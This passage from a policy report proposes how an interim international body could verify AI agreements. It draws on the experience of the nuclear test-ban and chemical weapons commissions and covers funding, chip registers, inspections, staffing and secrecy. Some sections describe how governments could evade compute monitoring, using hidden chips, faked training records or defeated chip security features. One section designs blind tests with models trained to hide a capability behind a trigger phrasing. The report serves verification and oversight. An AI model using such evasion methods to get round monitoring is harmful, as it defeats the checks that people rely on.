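If the United States paid nothing and China waited until December, the body would run out of money at the end of July, even if every other member paid on 1 January. At spending of about $11.6 million a month, it would need a reserve of about $47 million to last until December. This is close to what has happened at the United Nations. The United States did not pay its 2025 dues, and China has been paying late in the year to gain leverage, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Deseret News. In 2026 the United States owed the UN $2.04 billion and China owed $429 million, out of about $2.8 billion outstanding (United Nations (2026)).

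A smaller membership would make the problem worse. If 30 states joined and their UN shares added up to 80 per cent, the American share would rise to 27.5 per cent and the Chinese share to 25 per cent. The two countries would then owe $73 million, more than half the budget, while holding two of the 30 votes. The other members could cap each state's share, but they would have to make up the difference.

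These sums are small for either government. The American share of $30.6 million would buy only about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 2025 prices. The United States and China would more likely withhold the money for political reasons than for lack of funds. A coalition of other rich states could also afford to keep the staff employed during a dispute if they agreed in advance to cover missing contributions, but they could not replace access to American and Chinese data centres.

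### Computing time, host countries and company levies

The same figures show why an AI body would be tempted to accept donated computing time. It would need chips to test monitoring devices and evaluation methods on, and buying a few thousand could use up most of a year's budget, not counting electricity. A company or government could lend it a cluster instead.

The lender of a computing cluster might learn how inspectors detect a hidden training run, because the tests would run on its machines. It could also withdraw the cluster when it disliked the results, or steer the work towards its own products by lending only its own chips. The chemical weapons commission accepted American computers and software for planning inspections, and put them in the high-security part of its information system. In an AI body, China and the United States would be equally unlikely to accept such equipment from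 each other.

Borrowed computing time is therefore best for tests that the body is willing to publish. For secret detection methods it should buy its own chips, and it could repeat important tests on machines from rival lenders. Members should also be wary of counting computing time towards assessed contributions. If the United States paid its whole $30.6 million that way, the body would have plenty of chips but too little money for salaries. Members would also have to agree on what an hour on a chip was worth, and the lender would want the highest possible figure.

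Host-country support saved the chemical weapons commission far more money than the commission raised in cash gifts. The Netherlands provided free offices and conference rooms, while the commission's trust funds took in only about 640,000 guilders in gifts and participation fees, plus £60,000 from Britain for training. In return for free furniture and office equipment, the commission had to buy all its office supplies and service contracts, at normal prices, from a single supplier that The Hague chose.

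If the host country supplied an AI verification body's data centre, electricity and network connections, it could interrupt the work or give its own intelligence service access to the equipment. The United States and China would each have good reason to reject the other as host. A third country could provide the building, while the body chose its own technical suppliers and kept enough money to move if the host's support ended.

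**Company levies** would raise money from the industry that the body was preparing to inspect. If manufacturers sold 4 million AI chips a year at about $31,000 each, a levy of $35 a chip, roughly 0.1 per cent of the price, would bring in $140 million, enough for the whole budget. The payments would also give inspectors a rough check on the number of chips sold, although a company that hid chips would not pay the levy on them.

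However, a body that depended on this levy would lose income whenever governments restricted chip sales, so its staff would have a financial reason to oppose some of the limits they might later verify. Large manufacturers could also threaten to withhold payment if they disliked a proposed inspection method. Both problems would be smaller if governments collected the levy under their own laws and still owed their full assessed contributions, however much it raised. Governments would then bear the risk of weak chip sales, and no company could cut the body's budget by refusing to pay. The body would still depend on the US and Chinese governments to pass on the money.

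## What can be built and tested before a treaty is in force

When the test-ban commission's staff started work in March 1997, seismologists had been developing a monitoring system since the 1970s and already had a trial network running. The chemical weapons commission had less to build on, but it opened a laboratory and began testing other countries' chemists before its treaty took effect. An AI body could copy much of this work, though it would have no trial network to take over.

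### Trial networks before the treaty

The Conference on Disarmament's Group of Scientific Experts dates from 1976. Its task was to consider how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, including earthquakes and underground explosions (Ringdal, 1994). The group planned three technical tests, which *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes as among the steps towards today's system.

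The second test reached full scale between 22 April and 9 June 1991, when 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days, according to the Conference on Disarmament. The stations sent recordings of ground movement, and measurements taken from them, to experimental data centres, which processed the data and sent back the results. The experts were therefore testing the communications links and the analysis as well as the seismometers.

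The third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal 1996). In its second year it had 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations, according to a later report to the Conference on Disarmament. The finished treaty lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, so volunteers were already running a seismic network about three quarters of the planned size, although many of its stations would need upgrading.

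Ringdal considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group's work. The other three detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases.

The seismologists could run these trials without a treaty or a preparatory commission because governments were willing to share readings from their seismometers. AI companies would be more reluctant to share readings from their data centres, because those readings could reveal what they were working on, but trials could start with a few willing companies.

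### Building and running the stations

In April 1997 Working Group B, the commission's verification group, took less than two weeks to prepare an initial plan. According to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), it recommended that the commission should, that year:

- survey the sites of 55 stations;
- buy and install 18 seismic stations and one underwater-sound station, partly to fill gaps in the existing coverage;
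- develop the data centre in phases, and connect Vienna to a prototype in Arlington, Virginia;
- take over the seismologists' third test and keep it running on a voluntary basis.

The group also specified what each type of station had to achieve before the commission could certify it. The group wanted every station's data authenticated so that the data centre could tell whether anyone had altered it. An AI body would need to do the same for its chip monitors, preferably before it bought many of them.

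Work on inspections was much further behind. The group had only tentative lists of subjects to cover and recommended a seminar to discuss the technology.

The experts estimated that the remaining equipment would cost $130–140 million, and running and staffing the finished system $80–90 million a year. Building the rest of the network would therefore cost less than operating it for two years. Members of an AI body should expect a similar balance between building and operating costs if their treaty is slow to enter into force.

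The commission certified its first facilities in 2000 and had reached 300 by 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. It averaged about 16 a year over that period but has added only about one a year since, because the remaining sites are the hardest to reach or the most politically difficult. The network is now 91 per cent complete. In June 2025, 301 of the 321 stations were in place but only 292 had been certified, according to the CTBTO.

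A network of sensors can work well when it is 91 per cent complete, because neighbouring stations partly cover the gaps, but a chip register can't. Suppose the states in an AI agreement had 5 million chips and registered 91 per cent of them. The other 450,000 would be enough for four forbidden training runs of 100,000 chips each. The missing chips would probably belong to the least cooperative states, so the register would be least complete where inspectors most needed it.

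While the commission was building the network, the data centre in Vienna began collecting the stations' data and sharing it with signatories. This provisional operation lets the staff learn from running the system while its manual is still a draft.

### What the network has detected

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. Floyd's *Less testing was a choice* adds that this includes the smallest. The commission had not yet certified its 300th facility when North Korea carried out the last test, so the network worked as its designers intended while it was unfinished and the treaty was not in force.

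Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the network can now detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. That is half the 1,000 tonnes the network's designers aimed for and about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd runs the commission, so he has an interest in presenting the system well, but the North Korean results support his claim.

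The network may have missed some tests, since only the government responsible may know about a small secret one. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. The treaty bans even the smallest nuclear explosion, and Floyd accepts that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Provisional monitoring has therefore been much more useful for large explosions than for the small ones that governments now argue about.

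### Rehearsing an inspection

The commission can't carry out a real inspection, so it practices with simulated ones. In its thirty years it has held three full-scale rehearsals, called integrated field exercises, in Kazakhstan (2008), Jordan (2014) and Namibia (2026), according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in the Namibian exercise, which was due to end on 20 November. They brought about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). An international team wrote a scenario about a suspected nuclear test and planted physical evidence in the desert, without using any nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, another played the government of the inspected state, and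 others represented the countries that had asked for the inspection. The inspectors had to collect evidence and work out whether a nuclear explosion had taken place.

The planted evidence is the most useful part of this design because the organisers know what the inspectors should have found. Floyd also told Kommersant that planners working only on paper cannot foresee everything.

The commission had prepared for the full exercise with a smaller one in Hungary in 2024. More than 130 people from 42 countries took part for three weeks, but only 40 played inspectors, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024). The search covered 382 square kilometres of fairly mountainous country and used nearly 100 tonnes of equipment. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* describes the Hungarian exercise as the final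 preparatory step. The commission had originally planned the full exercise for 2025, so it ran a year late despite thirty years to prepare.

Earlier exercises led to specific changes. After the exercise in Kazakhstan, experts used its lessons to revise the draft list of inspection equipment and tried out a new format modelled on the OPCW's list. Exercises are therefore worth holding early, while the manual and the equipment list are still drafts. The last two exercises were twelve years apart, so a lesson from one could easily be out of date by the next.

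An exercise can imitate a hostile government's tactics, but it can't show how far a particular government would go. Namibia volunteered to host the exercise, and the people who played the inspected state had no real secrets to protect. A government accused of a real test might delay the inspectors at the airport or object to every instrument.

### The laboratory in Rijswijk

The chemical weapons commission opened its laboratory on 11 September 1996 in Rijswijk, near The Hague, seven weeks before the 65th ratification. It spent about 1.3 million guilders fitting out the leased building, roughly 1 per cent of its Part I budgets, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission. Eleven people worked there, including the staff of the equipment store.

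By April 1997 trainee inspectors were using three quarters of the 15,000 or so items the commission had bought. The staff had checked each item against requirements the members had agreed on before ordering it, and several member states had tested the major items themselves. An AI body could go further and let American and Chinese engineers each try to defeat a monitoring device before either government relied on it.

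Inspectors would also send samples to laboratories in member states, and the results might support an accusation against a government. The commission therefore required a laboratory seeking designation to have a recognised quality control system, to be accredited by an outside body, and to do well regularly in proficiency tests. In these tests, the organisation sent laboratories control samples to analyse. The secretariat announced each test at least two months ahead, and both new and returning laboratories could enter.

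The commission completed this work even though its members could not agree on which instruments inspectors could take into which sites. The rules for testing laboratories were probably easier to agree on because the tests do not open anyone's factory to inspection. Tests of AI evaluators would likewise not open data centres to inspection, so they would be a good first project for governments that are not ready to admit inspectors.

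### What an AI body could try now

Researchers have a fairly clear idea of what an AI body could test, but most of the technology is immature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the possible methods into six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
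| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips, to compare with what the owner declared | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity | Could fit existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use; effectiveness uncertain |
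| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Fairly simple; depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Already in use for other treaties; outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six. Their RAND working paper had not gone through formal peer review, and it covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months. They expect evading the three technical layers to remain possible until researchers make substantial progress.

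The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they may weaken with time. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Many employees might therefore know about a violation. If AI systems take over more of the research, a government could cheat with fewer people.

As of early 2025, most of the technical problems Baker and colleagues list were receiving little or no work. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure hardware that could monitor chips, and a further $2–10 million expected for related work. The test-ban commission set aside $12.6 million for its network and data centre in 1997 alone, after two decades of trials. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest running development and pilot programmes first, then asking world-class attackers to try to break the resulting devices, and only then manufacturing them.

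A trial chip register would be the simplest counterpart to the first monitoring stations. A few companies would list their chips, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 2 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 150 would include at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). But sampling a list can't reveal chips that were never on it. To test whether inspectors could detect those, the organisers could arrange for some of a manufacturer's sales to be left out of the owner's declaration, then have inspectors compare it with the manufacturer's records. None of this needs new technology, so an interim body could begin within months of finding willing companies.

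Checks on what the chips are doing are less mature. In a pilot, a company could run declared work on 1,000 chips and secretly use some of them for something else on certain days. Analysts would try to identify those days from power readings and network data. Even if the pilot succeeded, the method might not work as well on a larger scale. A consistent 5 per cent error in the power readings could hide the work of 50 chips in the pilot, which would hardly matter, but it could hide the work of 50,000 in a group of a million.

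Better sensors would help, but Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, or millions of devices in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. The analysts would also have to watch for faked records. Re-running random parts of a declared training run can expose false claims, but an owner might be able to invent results that pass this check. Researchers have yet to develop reliable tests for such fakes.

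Practice inspections of data centres, the counterpart to the Namibian exercise, could start earlier, since counting chips depends mainly on access. In one exercise, a company could declare 10,000 chips while the organisers hide another 300 in a room marked "storage" on the plans. The organisers could also swap the identifying numbers on a few servers and tell the host's staff to refuse one request for access. The inspectors would have three days to find the discrepancies and write a report. The exercise should include a building under construction, since the IAEA already checks nuclear facilities for hidden rooms and pipes during construction.

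A team that finds 300 chips in a storage room on such a visit has not shown that it could find an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared data centres as a supplement to their six layers, because inspectors first need some idea of where to look.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

The national institutes' joint test of Llama 3.1 showed whether their evaluators agreed, but the evaluators could all have missed the same thing. A blind test could check for this by using models whose abilities the organisers already knew, much as the OPCW uses control samples.

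The organisers could make 20 versions of an openly available model and train ten of them to break an invented cipher, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability. The chemical weapons commission took a similar precaution by requiring that samples for testing its on-site instruments contain no chemicals on the treaty's control lists. Some of the models trained to break the cipher would do so only when a user phrased a request in a certain way. The other ten models would receive the same amount of extra training on something else, so that evaluators couldn't pass just by noticing that a model had received extra training.

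Each team would have the same time and computing power, and would mark the capability as present or absent in every model. To pass, a team could miss no more than one of the ten planted capabilities and raise no more than one false alarm. Three teams might do this well:

| Team | Planted capabilities missed | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Pass |
| B | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Fail |
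| C | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Fail |

Team B found every dangerous model, but it also marked four harmless ones as dangerous. If the rules had limited only misses, Team B would have come first, tied with any team that marked all 20 models as dangerous.

A team that guessed at random would pass about once in 8,700 attempts. Telling a good team from a mediocre one is harder. A team that missed 5 per cent of the planted capabilities and had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would pass 84 per cent of the time. A team that missed 20 per cent, with the same false-alarm rate, would still pass 34 per cent of the time. If the body required teams to pass at least two of three tests, the better team's chance would rise to 93 per cent and the weaker team's would fall to 27 per cent. The OPCW's requirement that laboratories take part regularly makes sense because repeated tests distinguish better between good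 and mediocre teams.

The limit on false alarms may also have to be stricter in real use, where dangerous models could be rare. Suppose one model in 100 has the capability, and evaluators correctly identify 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones. They would raise about 11 false alarms for every real one. Having a second team confirm each finding would cut that to about one false alarm for every real one, provided the two teams didn't make the same mistakes, which they probably would if they used the same test questions.

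The organisers could use the same 20 models to compare auditing methods. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of auditor: fixed software tests, people who devise new questions as they go, and AI agents that do the same. People may spot things that fixed tests miss, but they could also remember secrets. One remedy is to physically isolate volunteers while they examine a model. For this, Baker and colleagues cite Harack and colleagues' 2025 report for the Oxford Martin School. An AI agent's memory can be wiped afterwards, but it is unclear when such agents will be reliable enough.

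An interim body could probably run a first test of this kind within a year, using existing models. Passing it would mean less than passing the chemists' test, because a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one a model learned in ordinary training. A nerve agent in a control sample is the same molecule as one from a weapons factory. Scher and Thiergart considered the science of evaluations to be at an early stage in 2024. A blind test could at least identify teams that are not yet ready to evaluate real models.

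### Practice without earthquakes

The test-ban network's staff can practise on natural events, because the network records earthquakes every day and also picks up volcanic eruptions and whale song. If a large earthquake shakes Japan and a nearby station records nothing, the staff in Vienna know that something is wrong with the station. Other seismologists record the same earthquake with their own instruments, so anyone can compare the results. Although there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, the analysts have had thousands of chances to practise telling natural events from explosions.

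Compute monitoring has no natural signal like this. Sensors in a data centre would record plenty of ordinary work, but analysts would usually have to rely on the owner's account of what that work was. If they missed a hidden training run, no outside observer would point it out, as a seismologist in another country could with a missed earthquake. After years without an alarm, they could still not know whether every company was complying or their instruments didn't work.

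The test-ban commission can test its sensors on earthquakes, but an interim AI verification body would have to stage its own test events. It could rent 1,000 chips for a week inside a monitored data centre and run an undeclared training job while its analysts tried to find it. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each trial would cost $336,000. Ten trials a year would cost about $3.4 million, or 2.4 per cent of a budget the size of the test-ban commission's.

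Artificial tests can mislead if they become too familiar. Analysts who had only looked for week-long jobs on 1,000 chips might overlook a month-long job spread over five sites. The United States and China should each design some of the hidden runs, so that the tests cover the ways each expects the other to cheat.

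## Recruiting, lending and rotating inspectors

The chemical weapons commission began training its first 148 inspectors in January 1997, less than four months before its treaty took effect. The course lasted 20 weeks, so the treaty was already in force when they finished. An AI body would need people who can count chips, interpret power readings and test models. Many of the best candidates would already work for the companies it was preparing to inspect.

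### From 123 posts to an inspectorate

The 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention raised the number of authorised posts in the OPCW Preparatory Commission's secretariat from 123 to 229. By 11 April 1997, more than five months later and 18 days before the treaty took effect, the commission had filled 175 of them. Nearly all the original posts were already occupied when the increase took effect, so it had filled only about half the new ones.

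The trainees were in addition to these posts. According to OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 135 of them completed the course, which ended with trial inspections in seven countries, including China, Germany and Japan. The organisation had carried out 125 inspections in 22 countries by the end of the year.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could have done more with a full staff. The CBW Conventions Bulletin's *Progress in The Hague* (1997) reports that in September 1997 the OPCW had filled 111 of its 140 inspector posts, and that its director-general had warned he could not recruit more inspectors unless members paid their contributions. The money arrived in the last three months of the year, but by then the OPCW had too few personnel officers to hire people quickly. It ended 1997 with 36.1 million guilders unspent,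 more than half of it from the inspectorate's budget. An interim AI body should have recruitment staff in place well before it needs inspectors.

*The Future BTWC Organisation* (Feakes, 1999) draws lessons from the OPCW for a planned biological weapons inspectorate. Feakes, who had spent 16 months as a researcher in the OPCW's secretariat, put the cost of recruiting a staff member at about 65,000 guilders and of training an inspector at 97,560, together about $81,000. The OPCW also needed some 20,000 visas for its 209 inspectors. AI inspectors would visit fewer countries, but some visas, such as an American one for a Chinese inspector, could be much harder to get.

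The signatories had decided that most inspectors should be full-time employees, with temporary ones on call. The temporary inspectors could help with the rush of first inspections, but only where confidentiality was not a serious problem. The OPCW also had a list of 55 outside experts, mostly in medicine or science, who could help investigate an alleged chemical attack.

The same mix would suit an AI body, because its first count of chips would take far more work than later visits. If it had to visit 300 data centres in six months, and each visit took six inspectors five days, the first count would take 9,000 inspector-days. The OPCW's inspectors averaged between 60 and 70 days of inspection each in the last seven months of 1997. At 60 days each, the AI body would need 150 inspectors for the first count. After that, 25 inspectors could revisit 100 sites a year. Temporary staff could do much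 of the first count, since checking serial numbers reveals relatively little about what the chips are computing. The body should use its own employees wherever inspectors have to see code.

### Inspectors from states that had not ratified

Before the chemical weapons treaty took effect, the preparatory commission hired only citizens of states that had signed it. Afterwards, the treaty allowed the OPCW to employ only citizens of states that had ratified it. A person from a state that had signed but not ratified could therefore complete the training and be ineligible for the job.

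When the treaty took effect, the OPCW hired 111 of the 135 trainees who had finished the course. It therefore started without the other 24, or 18 per cent of those trained, though it hired 14 of them later that year.

Russia, the most important absentee, had the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tons, but did not ratify until 5 November 1997. The Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104* reports that the OPCW had no Russian inspectors or other staff during the treaty's first six months. Their absence probably did little harm to the inspections themselves, because Russian sites were not yet open to inspection and 77 per cent of inspector-days in 1997 were in the United States.

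Under the same rule, an AI inspectorate could lose much more of its staff. If a quarter of the inspectors were Chinese and China ratified six months late, the inspectorate would lose them just as the first declarations arrived. Drafters could let citizens of signatory states stay for two years after entry into force. Governments would then have slightly less reason to ratify quickly, but a few dozen jobs seem very unlikely to decide whether China ratified.

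States that ratified late also wanted jobs for their citizens. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, members at the end of 1997 had to balance those demands against the director-general's wish for more staff and the large contributors' wish to control costs. Feakes reports that members created or upgraded several posts for the newcomers in the 1998 budget. The OPCW also had nine posts just below the top level, shared among five regional groups, although Feakes thought it could have managed with fewer. In line with the understanding of 1993, José Bustani of Brazil became the first director-general, after a British executive secretary.

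Governments could also reject individual inspectors. The OPCW circulated a list of names, and states had 30 days to object. In an AI agreement, the United States and China might reject all of each other's inspectors. Each would then have to trust a team with none of its own citizens to inspect the other. The rules could let a government reject an inspector only if it accepted a replacement of the same nationality.

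### The seven-year limit

In late 1998 the OPCW's members had still not decided whether its staff could make a career there. The following year they limited service to seven years. The test-ban commission also limits its professional staff to seven years, with exceptions when it needs to keep essential expertise. Lassina Zerbo, for example, ran its data centre for nearly nine years before he became executive secretary.

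A limit on inspectors' tenure prevents the same people from holding the best jobs for decades, which matters when many governments want their citizens to have a turn. It also brings in recent technical knowledge and spreads expertise as former inspectors go home to work for their own governments. Recent knowledge would be a large benefit for AI verification, because an engineer who left a laboratory seven years ago would have left before ChatGPT existed.

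Limiting how long specialists can serve means constantly replacing them. If a body has 200 specialists and none can stay longer than seven years, at least 28 or 29 (200 ÷ 7) will leave each year once hiring is steady. The number will be higher in practice because some people leave early. If 10 per cent of the staff left each year before reaching the limit, the body would have to replace about 38 a year in total.

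With the minimum turnover, the average specialist would have three and a half years' experience in the job. If new staff trained for 20 weeks, as the first chemical weapons inspectors did, about 11 of the 200 would be in training at any time. That is manageable, but rare experience would be harder to replace. Under the seven-year limit, for example, nobody could have been on the test-ban commission's staff for both of its last two full rehearsals.

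The OPCW recruited most of its first 209 inspectors in less than two years. If a new AI body did the same and strictly applied the seven-year limit on service, most of its experienced inspectors would leave within two years of each other. It could avoid this by giving the first recruits contracts of different lengths, between four and nine years, and applying the limit to everyone hired afterwards.

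Staff at both organisations can take employment disputes to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, and some have challenged the service limit there. The tribunal generally lets an organisation decide whether to renew a fixed-term contract, but it checks that the organisation followed its own rules and gave proper reasons. Disputes are more likely when staff are hired before the rules are final. The OPCW's first inspectors started work under interim regulations, without knowing how long they could stay. An AI body should set its service limit before it signs its first contracts, and allow exceptions for a fixed share of posts, perhaps one in ten, so that managers do not have to argue over each case.

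The OPCW has since allowed its director-general to rehire some former inspectors. An AI body could go further and keep a reserve of former staff who return for a few weeks each year. They would remember how earlier trials went wrong, though the body would have to check where they had worked in the meantime.

### Experts lent by governments

Secondment is a quicker way to get experienced people. A government or company lends an expert to the international body but usually keeps paying the salary. The chemical weapons commission accepted some staff on these terms. In February 1993 it had also hoped to borrow three officials from the United Nations, but the UN could not release them, as OPCW recorded. The commission looked for recently retired UN staff instead.

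The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) depended on secondment much more heavily. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had to start within weeks, and no international inspectorate for biological weapons existed. Most people who knew how to make or detect such weapons worked for governments, so UNSCOM borrowed them.

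The skill of UNSCOM's specialists made a difference. Iraq denied having had a programme to produce biological weapons, but they found that it had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced them. An experienced AI inspector might similarly notice that a company had bought far more networking equipment than its declared chips required, which a newly trained inspector following a checklist could miss.

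The experts lent to UNSCOM still worked for their governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. Although it also had other reasons for obstructing them, the reports made it much harder for other governments to defend UNSCOM. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

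In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, UNMOVIC employed its staff on UN contracts and paid them itself. Governments could give it intelligence, but Blix insisted that they get none in return. UNMOVIC also trained a reserve of inspectors while Iraq was still refusing to admit them, which is close to what an interim AI body would do.

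Some UNSCOM veterans complained that UNMOVIC had given up too much experience. After inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC's teams still found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of dozens of them. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, nor did American-led investigators after the 2003 invasion. This suggests that an inspectorate can pay its own staff and still do competent work, although UNMOVIC had nearly three years to prepare and could use what UNSCOM had learned.

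Governments would be even more tempted to use lent staff as spies in AI inspections than they were with UNSCOM, because an engineer lent by the US government might see how a Chinese laboratory trains its best model, while an UNSCOM expert could learn about the weapons of a defeated state. The body should therefore directly employ everyone who inspects a working data centre. Governments and companies could still lend people for work that does not involve another party's secrets, such as teaching, writing test software or trying to break a monitoring device.

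### The removal of José Bustani

Paying the staff does not protect them if a powerful member can remove the head of their organisation. In 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously reappointed its head, Bustani, for a second term, due to end in 2005. Two years later the United States accused him of mismanagement and of taking on roles outside the organisation's remit, and called for him to go. Bustani believed the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty, which could have led to OPCW inspections there while it was considering war. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and the organisation was short of money.

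On 22 April 2002 a special session of the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. He complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. It held that members must not be able to remove an international organisation's head at their discretion, because this would endanger the independence of the whole staff. They could remove a director-general only in exceptional cases and with proper safeguards, such as a chance to answer specific charges. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

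The ruling did not reinstate him, and the OPCW had appointed a successor a year earlier. A large contributor could consider the compensation a small price for removing a director it disliked.

The head of an AI body might have to report that sensors in an American or Chinese data centre had stopped working, and that country might then seek the head's dismissal. The founding resolution should therefore list the grounds for dismissal, such as serious misconduct, and have independent judges hear the case before members vote. A single term of six or seven years would also help, because a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please members.

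### Competing with AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. Anthropic was then advertising many research posts at more than $300,000 plus shares. An interim body with 200 specialists would be about twice the size of the British institute, the best-funded national one, and would probably have to hire some of the institute's staff.

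The interim body could not afford to match company pay for everyone. Paying 200 specialists $180,000 each would cost $36 million a year, or 26 per cent of a budget the size of the test-ban commission's. Paying them $500,000 each would cost $100 million, or 72 per cent.

Most of the inspectors would not need to be leading AI researchers. Former nuclear and chemical inspectors could run site visits, and network engineers could check the links between chips. If 40 of the 200 inspectors needed recent experience at a frontier laboratory, paying each a $200,000 supplement would cost $8 million. The test-ban commission and the OPCW follow the UN's pay scales, which leave little room for such exceptions. The members of an AI body would therefore have to authorise the supplement, and other staff would probably resent it.

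**Shares** create a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of shares in her former employer, and her report would delay a new model and reduce the shares' value by 5 per cent. She would lose $100,000, more than half her $180,000 salary. The simplest solution is to sell the shares before she joins, but employees of private companies often cannot sell whenever they like. Handing the shares to a trustee would not help much, since she would still know what the trust contained. Until she could sell, she should not work on any case involving that company or its close competitors.

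Cooling-off periods would have to apply both before and after the job. New staff could be barred from inspecting a former employer for two years. Leavers are a harder problem, especially with a seven-year limit on service, because every inspector knows that she will need another job and that the companies she inspects are likely to offer the best ones. A one-year ban on working for those companies would be fairer and easier to enforce if the body paid leavers during that time. Full pay for 29 leavers at $180,000 each would cost about $5.2 million a year, or just under 4 per cent of the budget. The expense would be worthwhile because inspectors might otherwise be afraid to annoy a future employer.

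Security clearance is the check most likely to delay the work. The OPCW stored its first declarations in safes for up to 30 days while its staff obtained clearance to read them, and some members complained that the list of people to be cleared was too long. The United States and China would each hesitate to accept the other's vetting, and a clearance from either government might come with duties to its intelligence services. An AI body would need its own vetting office, with standards that both governments had approved. The office could first clear the staff who count chips, since they need little secret information, and then a smaller group to examine code and model weights. If the two governments could not agree on whom to clear, the interim body would at least discover this before a treaty's 30-day deadline began.

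## Protecting state and company secrets

The test-ban commission shares its monitoring data with every signatory. The signals travel through the earth, the sea and the air, so other countries can often record them too. Chemical weapons inspectors enter private factories, where they may see production methods and customer lists that a competitor would pay for. The CWC therefore has a Confidentiality Annex, and the OPCW has a policy of nearly 70 pages on how to apply it. AI inspections would be much more like chemical weapons inspections, and some of the secrets would be easier to steal.

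### Open data and classified declarations

Members of the test-ban commission get both the stations' recordings and the staff's analysis. The 1996 resolution, as published by CTBTO, directs the commission to specify how much data each state will receive free. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can ask its own seismologists to examine the same recordings, which makes the commission's findings easier to believe.

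The resolution also lists confidentiality procedures among the commission's tasks. These procedures matter most for on-site inspections, which could take foreigners onto a military site. Station data can be awkward for governments too, as the Russian stations that stopped sending data in 2019 suggest.

Under the CWC, the OPCW must inspect in the least intrusive way that still does the job, and may ask only for information it needs. A state that submits information decides how secret it is. In the current version of its policy, OPCW (2017) gives three levels:

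| Level | Effect of a leak | Examples | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters | Only staff who need it get access; the secretariat logs who saw it and when |
| Protected | Could do substantial damage | Unpublished production methods; inspection plans and reports | As above, and permission must refer to the person's specific duties |
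| Highly Protected | Would do serious damage | Samples; site photographs; customer lists | As above, with written permission for each case; copying normally needs a second, senior person's consent, and each copy has a number |

At the OPCW, rank alone does not entitle anyone to see a file. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gets access to confidential information about that state, so the first declarations sat in safes. Where possible, staff file information about a factory under a code instead of its name.

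Even if a state gives its declaration a high classification, the treaty entitles other members to the information they need to judge compliance. Those members must protect the information at least as well as comparable secrets of their own.

States have little reason to choose a low classification level, since the OPCW bears most of the cost of handling the documents. By October 1998 it had received 24,357 pages of declarations and related material. Feakes reports that states had classified 93 per cent of them, mostly at the two highest levels, and that handling them significantly strained the verification staff. Some members complained that the reports they received contained too little information to judge whether others were complying. Other members replied that national security had to come first.

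An AI body could reduce this problem by making classifications expire. Under the OPCW's policy, a classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit, and only that state can lower it. The number of chips in a data centre may be sensitive now but of little interest after three years, so that would be a reasonable default, with longer protection for building plans and security arrangements.

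### The secure network in The Hague

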